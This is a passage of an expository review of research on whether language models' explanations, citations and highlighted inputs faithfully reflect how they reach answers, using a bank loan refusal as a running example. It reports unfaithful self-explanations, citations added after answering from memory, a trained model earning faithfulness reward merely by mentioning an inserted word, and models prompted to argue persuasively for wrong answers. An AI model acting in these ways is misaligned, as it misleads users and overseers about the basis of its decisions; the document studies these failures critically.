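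Lindsey's main experiment tested whether a model could detect a change to its current state. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations when he asked it to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get an activation pattern for the concept. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added one of the patterns to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

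To succeed, the model had to report the planted thought before naming the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the thought's presence from its own text, and then identify the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best settings. When Lindsey planted nothing, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

Lindsey used unrelated questions whose correct answer was no to check whether planting a pattern simply made the model more likely to say yes, and it didn't increase the number of yes answers. The wording of the main question did matter a great deal. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the planted concept.

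One possible mechanism is a detector that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence for something like this in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify which concept was involved. They often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed less text to detect the change than to name the right concept.

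In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false positives. Detection was strongest when the model was in its usual role of assistant, which it learns in further training after it has learned to predict text. They infer that this later training is largely what brings out the ability. Lindsey similarly found that models without it had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

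An alarm of this kind would be of limited use to the refused applicant. It might let the bank's model report that something about her application had an unusual effect, but not identify her postcode as the cause. If the model then named her debts as the cause, the accurate part of its report would make the invented part more convincing.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. They searched Claude models for internal patterns that can affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h$ at one token $t$ would affect the final layer's activations $z$ at each position $s$, from that token onwards:

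$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The mean covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, links each token in the vocabulary to an internal pattern. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts that the model could generally talk about, even if it isn't about to mention them. The researchers define the J-space as the space built from combinations of a few of these patterns.

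In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Most of what the model represents about a concept is apparently not in a form it can report.

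A model's intermediate results can be in a form that it could report. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through the layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of carrying the 1, by contrast, was about how it did a single addition. The two cases involve different models, but they suggest that models may be able to report intermediate results and not the operations that produce them.

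Another experiment is more troubling for self-explanation. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Its report depended on a real internal state, but one that did not determine which language it wrote in.

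A question can also make information reportable. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places without any number appearing in the J-space. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and it answered 46. Similarly, an applicant's question about her postcode might lead the bank's model to report information that its original explanation left out. However, reporting that a line has 46 characters is different from identifying its length as the reason for the line break. The bank's model could report everything it associates with her postcode and still have to guess whether any of it changed the decision.

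Gurnee and colleagues selected patterns for their effect on words, so they expected some connection with the model's reports. This selection doesn't explain why the patterns also matter for silent reasoning. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active patterns left the model able to write fluently but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept's absence from the J-space doesn't prove that the model couldn't report it.

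These experiments support a weaker conclusion than Sarkar's. Models sometimes have access to relevant internal states, but their access is patchy and they fill the gaps with plausible text. Sarkar proposes that a chat service, when asked to explain an answer, should say that it is "incapable of explaining" its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against the answer. "Incapable" now looks too strong, but the rest of the proposal still makes sense, because a user can assess those arguments without knowing how the model reached its answer.

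### Training models to disclose influences

Developers could also try to train models to explain themselves better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, published in July 2026, tested this on two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The researchers checked whether a model's answer changed when they inserted text into the question, either a single random word or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

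In the paper's example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. It first answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of this second answer should mention the word "secretly".

The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the two kinds of case, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would be right only half the time.

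They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention across all the questions. A score of 0 means the mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means they match it perfectly. The table shows the scores before and after training on the same kind of insertion used in the test.

| Insertion | Model | New questions from the training datasets | Questions from other datasets |
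|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Llama 3.1 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinions | Qwen3 | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random words | Llama 3.1 | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen3 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

If a model mentions the insertion in half the cases, a score of 0.66 means it is right about 83% of the time. A score of 0.25 corresponds to 62%, and 0.07 to 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

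Training on opinions clearly carried over to other datasets, especially for Qwen3, but training on random words didn't. One likely reason is that the opinions, unlike the random words, followed a small set of templates, so a model could learn to recognise their form.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. The paper highlights a score of 0.18 for Llama 3.1, which the text attributes to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions. In the results table, that score belongs to a model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and the score for the direction described in the text is only 0.06. A bank couldn't assume from these results that a model trained to disclose opinions would also disclose its use of postcodes.

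The researchers also used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this, although the scores in the paper's text don't match those in its tables. But when asked for an explanation, the same models still tended to write generic reasons that left out the insertion's influence.

### Passing the test without being truthful

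The reward counts any mention of the inserted word, even if the explanation doesn't present it as an influence. In one of the paper's examples, Remy is in a hurry while giving directions, and the model has to say what he will want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one of the options changed the model's choice from giving organised directions to making sure they were accurate.

After training, one model explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the model's choice and doesn't suggest that the odd word "tutorially" affected that choice. It still earned the full reward because it contains the word.

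A model could also earn rewards by learning which insertions usually change answers. For example, it might learn that opinions have more effect on difficult questions, and mention them there. This would be a theory about its behaviour, like the shoppers' theory about stockings, though more accurate. The study didn't train a second model to predict what influenced the first one's answers, so it can't distinguish such a theory from access to the model's own states.

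Another weakness is that, before training, the researchers labelled which insertions had changed the answer, and they didn't update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. The paper also describes the final evaluation inconsistently, in one place as based on the trained model's decisions and in another as based on the original model's.

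The researchers checked for some forms of cheating and found no significant increase in copying from the question when the model correctly mentioned an influence. Explanations became shorter, particularly when they left out the insertion, which the researchers interpret as a way of avoiding false mentions. Shorter explanations might also omit other influences, which the reward doesn't penalise because it covers only the insertion.

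Some other training methods change how a model decides instead of what it discloses about its decisions. Chua and colleagues trained models to be less susceptible to biasing cues, which leaves fewer hidden influences to report. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the internal patterns that the training produced largely reversed the improvement.

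Changing how the bank's model decides could help the loan applicant more than improving what it discloses. If training the model to cite only debts also made it stop using postcodes, its explanation would become faithful because the decision had changed to match it. But if the training changed only what the model wrote, she could be refused with the same explanation while the model still used postcodes. The bank would have to rerun applications with different postcodes to find out which had happened.

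## Citations, highlighted inputs and re-run questions

A bank can rerun an application with a different postcode to test whether postcode affects its model's decision, without relying on the model's own explanation. Highlighted words also avoid relying on that explanation if a separate calculation chooses them. In some products a search program attaches the citations, but in many others the model writes them as part of its answer, which makes them another form of self-explanation.

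### Support and use

A citation suggests both that the source supports the claim and that the model got the claim from that source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful only if it is correct, the model received the source, and the source causally affected the claim.

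Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model has to name the capital of Germany. It receives one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If it answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct. But the model may have generated the answer from its training and only then matched it to a document, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way.

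Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can read the document and ignore the difference. The difference matters more in the loan example. Suppose the display links to the bank's lending policy, which limits debt payments to 35% of income, and the applicant's payments are 37.5% of hers. The policy supports the refusal whether or not the model used it. If the bank later raises the limit to 45%, a model that took the figure from the policy will apply the new limit, but a model that relied on its memory may keep refusing applicants like her and citing the same policy.

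Some systems can't produce faithful citations. *MedCite* (2025) describes a design in which the LLM first answers a medical question without citations. A program then searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and attaches documents that fit each statement, for example the top three. These may be excellent sources for checking the answer, but the model hadn't seen them when it wrote the answer. Other systems search before the model answers and then run a second, independent search for the citations, which has the same flaw. A model that writes its citations while answering from documents can cite faithfully, but isn't guaranteed to.

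### Planting a phrase and changing a fact

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its cited answers, added it to a different document, and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

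Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. When the researchers altered relevant passages that the model had not cited, it switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

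These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers in which the planted phrase did not reappear. They also added a control, which showed that counting every citation of a document can be misleading. When a researcher plants a phrase in a document that the answer already cites elsewhere, this method gives a rate of 79% to 90%. The rate is 100% without the planted phrase, because the researcher chose a document the model was already citing. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives 11% to 20%.

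Planting words in a passage shows that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words. It doesn't show that the model answered from memory, since the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then put the wrong citation number beside it. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model might be following its instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, because it was told to answer from the passages and the planted words are in that one. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

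A more direct test changes the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it must have drawn on its memory. When they changed the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When they moved the launch of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date is absurd.

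Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models added citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200. A model is right to reject a passage that says a medieval empire was founded in 1866, so Abbas and colleagues suggest describing the result as resistance to contradicting evidence. The altered passages also contradict the model's memory, which is rare in normal use. Usually the two agree, and either could be enough to produce the answer, like the debts and the postcode in the third version of the loan example. The test can show which one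 the model relied on only when they disagree.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the source of its citations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones affected its decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, in this case Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most important factors.

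Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed and hardly changed the accuracy of its answers. The paper concludes that a model can decide whether to cite in parallel with working out its answer. This is still partly a hypothesis, because the method finds the components that matter without tracing the connections between them. Most of the work also used very short documents containing a single fact.

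### How often sources support the claim

Readers can check whether a cited source supports a claim, and recent measurements suggest that it often does not. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page.

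When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links were almost as good as before.

A claim could fail the check without being false, because the LLM judge also failed claims when the page didn't contain the fact or when the judge was uncertain. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may concern sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover.

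Other studies report different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found accuracy of 40% to 80% among research products and noted that some systems list many links they never cite in the text. There is no single error rate for LLM citations because the questions, products and standards differ between studies.

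A claim can also overstate a source that supports part of it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used LLMs to search each report's cited sources for evidence for and against its conclusions, then to score how overstated each conclusion was from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more marks a materially misleading conclusion. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

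Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was one of the two systems that overstated least. So how often a system opens the pages it cites can't explain much of the difference between systems. Singha Roy and colleagues think that reading the full documents would reduce overstatement, which is plausible.

Abbas and colleagues tested four programs that check whether citations support an answer, and none was usefully better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They argue that the cause is structural, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it doesn't fit their experiment, in which the altered passages no longer contained the value in the answer. A careful reader comparing 1037 with 1866 would have noticed the mismatch, so the programs' apparent failure to notice it is a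 weakness of the programs.

### Attribution by removal

The simplest way to calculate an attribution score is to delete one part of the input, run the model again, and record how much the answer or its probability changes. This fails when parts of the input duplicate each other. Suppose a model needs passage A or passage B to answer a question, and either is enough. Deleting one changes nothing because the other remains, so both score zero even though the model needed one of them.

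Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every order in which the parts could arrive. If A arrives first, it makes the answer possible and gets all the credit, and B then adds nothing. If B arrives first, B gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage one half. In general, the score of part $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ parts is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

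Here $v(S)$ is the result, such as the probability of the original answer, when the model receives only the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

The same calculation works for the three versions of the loan example if we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and replace a detail instead of deleting it. Payments of 900 become 200, and the applicant's postcode becomes a different one.

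| Version | Debts, changed alone | Postcode, changed alone | Debts, Shapley value | Postcode, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The postcode alone decides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The refusal needs both | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

In the last row, Shapley values detect the influence that the simpler test misses. But the last two rows have the same Shapley values, although paying off her debts would get the applicant the loan only if both causes are needed for the refusal. She could not tell from a display that highlights her debts and her postcode equally whether paying off her debts would be enough.

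Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every combination of parts. Ten passages have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 subsets, and 20 passages have more than a million. A live system therefore has to group the text into fewer parts or test only a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP, a common method, estimates the Shapley values by testing a sample and fitting a weighted linear formula to the results. ContextCite, which traces answers to their context, also fits a simple formula to the results of random deletions and needs 32 to 256 calculations per claim.

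Deleting a passage and altering it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model used it. Abbas and colleagues found 220 answers for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the same date or number without any passages. A test that deleted the passages and checked whether the value changed would have attributed none of these answers to the passages. But when the researchers altered the value in the passages, the model followed the altered version in 191 of the 220 cases. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

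Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the passages worked better. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, this method ranked them correctly about 79% of the time on average. But even its best warnings were wrong more often than right, because answers from memory are fairly rare. It also needs token probabilities that the leading commercial models don't provide.

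### Three tools for questioning a model

LLMCheckup, Wang and colleagues' chat tool, combines calculated explanations with ones the model writes. If a user asks which words mattered, the tool calculates attribution scores. One of its methods removes words and fits a simple formula to the results. Others measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, or use the model's attention weights. If the user asks for a reason, or for an edited input that would change the answer, the LLM that gave the answer writes it.

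Wang and colleagues tested how well models translate users' questions into commands and automatically scored the tool's rewording of inputs. They ran no user study, so their results don't show whether people understand a model better after using the tool.

In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise LLMCheckup for using the model's own account of its answer, and their tool of the same name avoids doing so. The user enters a prompt, defines the answer of interest (such as any reply containing "no"), and divides the prompt into words, phrases, sentences or larger groups. CafGa then removes random combinations of these groups, requests ten responses to each altered prompt, and calculates how often the chosen answer appears. It uses these rates to estimate Shapley values with KernelSHAP, and colours the text by those values.

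The time available determines how many combinations CafGa can try. With 30 seconds and 20 requests a second, for instance, it tries 600. It also plots how quickly the answer changes as it removes groups from the prompt, or adds them to an empty one, starting with the highest-scoring. If the scores are good, the first few groups should account for most of the change.

In one example, the model correctly advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identified roughly the right places in the text. Scoring smaller groups of words then picked out phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the tool's measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned correctly, but the scores show only that these phrases mattered, not how the model combined them.

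In the evaluation of CafGa, ten people used the tool to make explanations. On a seven-point scale, the six with machine learning experience rated its ease of use at 5.0 and the four novices at 3.0, though both groups found it helpful (5.8 and 6.3). Four experts then compared these explanations with ones from two automatic methods and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time. The sample is tiny, and the experts had no independent record of what had driven the model's answers. Their preference is therefore evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness.

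Randomly deleting words from an input can break its grammar. Deleting "neck" from "intense pain in the neck" leaves a dangling "in the", and the model's output may then change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing information. LLM Analyzer, presented in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by using a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which words must stay or go together. Users can adjust these segments and supply replacements, and the tool generates counterfactual inputs from them.

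It calculates KernelSHAP scores from the model's answers and lets users see the individual cases and group them by the segments they contain. This is useful when causes interact. A table of all four combinations of debts and postcode would distinguish the second and third versions of the loan example, which Shapley values alone cannot do.

Cheng and colleagues asked people who work with LLMs to use the tool on a question that required several steps of reasoning, and to find out why the model gave its answer, what would change that answer, and what would not. All of them completed the tasks and gave positive feedback. As with CafGa, this is better evidence that people can use the tool than that they form correct beliefs about the model.

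### Rerunning the loan application

For the refused applicant, the bank can use a simpler test. It submits her application 20 times as she wrote it and 20 times with a different postcode, starting a fresh conversation each time. The model refuses 18 of the 20 with her own postcode and 5 of the 20 with the different one.

The bank needs repeated runs because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose the true refusal rates are 90% at her postcode and 25% at the other. A single run of each version would show a refusal at hers and an approval at the other only 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time. Otherwise the bank would see no difference or the opposite pattern. If the model instead refused half of all runs regardless of postcode, a single pair would still make her postcode look decisive a quarter of the time, even though it had no effect.

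With 20 runs of each version, the observed difference is 65 percentage points. If the postcode had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 15,000 such tests. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35 to 81 points.

The bank can conclude that her postcode makes refusal much more likely than the other postcode does, for this application, model and prompt. If the displayed reason mentions only her debts, it is incomplete, even if it sounds reasonable.

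The result is less conclusive about her own refusal. At these rates, about five of the 18 refusals would have happened at the other address too, and the test can't show whether hers was one of them. It also can't show whether her debts mattered, since the payments were 900 in all 40 runs. The bank could repeat both sets with payments of 200, bringing the total to 80 runs, to find out whether the two factors interact. It should also try several other postcodes, because the one it chose may be unusually favourable rather than hers being unusually bad.

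### Where changing the input goes wrong

An altered application has to remain believable. If the bank deleted the postcode instead of replacing it, the model might refuse the application because it was incomplete. If the new postcode didn't match the street name, the model might flag the application as fraudulent, and the bank would wrongly attribute the result to the postcode instead of the mismatch. Or the model might infer the neighbourhood from the street name and ignore the new postcode, in which case the test would understate the influence of her address. LLM Analyzer's grammatical rules wouldn't catch either problem, because both applications would be in correct English.

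The number of runs grows quickly if the bank doesn't already suspect the postcode. For a form with 30 details, changing each one separately takes 620 runs, 20 of the original and 20 of each altered copy. Changing every pair of details together would add another 8,700 and still miss effects that depend on three details. The bank can reserve the larger tests for a sample of applications, but then most applicants will receive a reason that nobody has tested on their case.

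More runs would make the refusal rates more precise but wouldn't reveal the internal calculation behind them. The bank's engineers may need to understand that calculation to fix the problem, because removing the postcode from the form will do little if the model produces the same result from her street name.

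## How justifications change what readers believe and catch

A bank can learn how its model behaves by rerunning applications, but the loan officer who reviews each decision usually sees only the answer and the display beside it. The display might help her catch a wrong answer, for example if the text gives 900 divided by 2,400 as 47.5%. It might help her trust the model to the right degree, so that she accepts its decisions more readily when they are likely to be right. It might also help her understand why the model refused the applicant, which would let her predict its decision for another postcode.

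A display can do one of these things without the others. An officer who spots the bad division has caught a mistake but still knows nothing about the postcode. If she knows that the model is right nine times in ten, her trust in it is about right on average, but she can't tell which decisions are wrong. Most experiments with readers measure how many errors they catch or how much they trust the answers, and few measure whether they understand what produced those answers.

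### Checking a worked solution

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; presented at IUI 2026, a conference on user interfaces) tested how well people catch errors in step-by-step reasoning. The results cover 125 students at two US universities, after the researchers excluded four people who worked suspiciously fast or slowly. Each student read ten solutions to school maths problems, marked each one correct or incorrect, and identified the faulty step in any they marked incorrect.

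Each student saw only one of four formats. The first was plain text, the second showed the text one step at a time, the third turned the steps into simple code, and the fourth drew them as a graph, with boxes for the quantities and lines for the operations connecting them. The last three were interactive, and they also put the problem beside the solution, summarised it, and gave each quantity its own colour.

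| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats led to better verdicts than plain text and helped readers find the faulty step, but verdicts did not differ reliably among the three. The features they share may explain much of the improvement, and the graph may add little. No two formats differed reliably in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least some of them are probably wrong.

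The verdict scores are weak evidence that students found errors, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who distrusted every solution and marked them all incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students found the faulty step 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with plain text.

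The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about 31 such judgments per format. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions and might have tired the students. But false alarms matter a great deal when most answers are right. If an LLM gets 40 of 1,000 problems wrong, and readers flag 85% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, they will flag 34 wrong solutions and 192 correct ones.

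The experiment also had no group that worked without a solution to read. One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. An undergraduate could probably work out the answer, 50, in about the minute it took to check the LLM's solution, and then compare the two answers. The experiment shows that a graph is better than paragraphs for checking a solution, but it doesn't show that either is better than solving the problem independently.

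The results also cannot show whether a display reveals the basis of an answer, because the students were not looking at reasoning that had led a model to its answer. The researchers took solutions with labelled mistakes from an existing collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert them into the four formats. The study therefore measures how well people check the text in front of them.

The same limit would apply to a live model. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. The arithmetic in its explanation was correct, so a perfect checker would have approved it, even though the model had apparently added the numbers another way.

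Zhou and colleagues conclude that interactive formats promote more appropriate reliance on LLM reasoning. This goes beyond their evidence, because they told the students to look for mistakes. Outside a study, people have to decide for themselves whether to check.

### Explanations beside wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three web links, or both. Participants then gave their own answers. They could open the links but not search the web.

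| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When no justification was shown, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and the wrong answer to such questions tends to sound more plausible.

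Over-reliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, rose from 78.2% to 82.8% when readers saw an explanation. Each figure is based on 308 answers, so the 4.6-point difference alone could be due to chance. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by more, and that effect was statistically clear, but the paper reports no reliable difference between the two effects. The safest reading is that explanations made people agree more in general, largely regardless of whether Theta was right.

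The explanations changed people's attitudes more than they changed their answers. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. That drop may matter more than the rise in agreement, because asking a follow-up question can help people discover a mistake.

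Other researchers have asked LLMs to argue for wrong answers. In an early example, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models to convince an audience that the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions was definitely correct. Online workers rated how convincing that answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

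All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was sizeable. Even that increase is hard to interpret, because scores given before anyone had read an explanation differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any explanation changed them. GPT-4 may have looked more persuasive partly because its raters started out more sceptical. The researchers also express alarm at how often the explanations stressed the chosen answer's advantages over the alternatives, although their prompt had told the models to say why the other options were wrong.

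Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also included right answers. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. The researchers collected 3,000 human ratings of the answers, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings made without the arguments.

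An argument in favour of a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. Wrong answers with a supporting argument still scored about a point below right answers with one.

Arguments for right answers had the opposite effect, lowering those answers' ratings by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is plausible, they infer that it is only plausible. If so, an unnecessary justification can make readers doubt a good answer.

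In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) treat explanations as a security risk. They consider attacks on the person who reads a model's output, whereas attackers usually try to change the output itself. In their study of more than 200 people, participants saw AI decisions with either ordinary or deliberately misleading explanations, and most based their trust on the explanation.

Deliberate persuasion is a harder test for readers than an honest mistake, though perhaps only slightly. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT defend preselected answers, and they report that its replies resembled those it gave when simply asked the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that LLMs tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may also persuade because it fits what the reader already believes. In one 2026 test, reasoning text also made an automated reviewer miss more violations.

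### Long explanations and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an LLM's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

The researchers scored the estimates in two ways. Calibration error measures how far people's confidence is from the actual success rate. It sorts the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence, then averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group:

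$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

If the bank's model is right in 60 of 100 cases and the loan officer gives every decision a 60% chance of being right, her calibration error is zero, but she can't tell which 40 decisions to review. Discrimination measures how well her confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. It is the chance that she is more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

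With ordinary explanations, participants' discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models had calculated for their own answers scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach readers.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The shortest replies were about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word replies.

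People were also much less confident when a reply began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its calculated probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved. This simulation used responses they had already collected, so it can't show how people would adapt to a product that worked this way.

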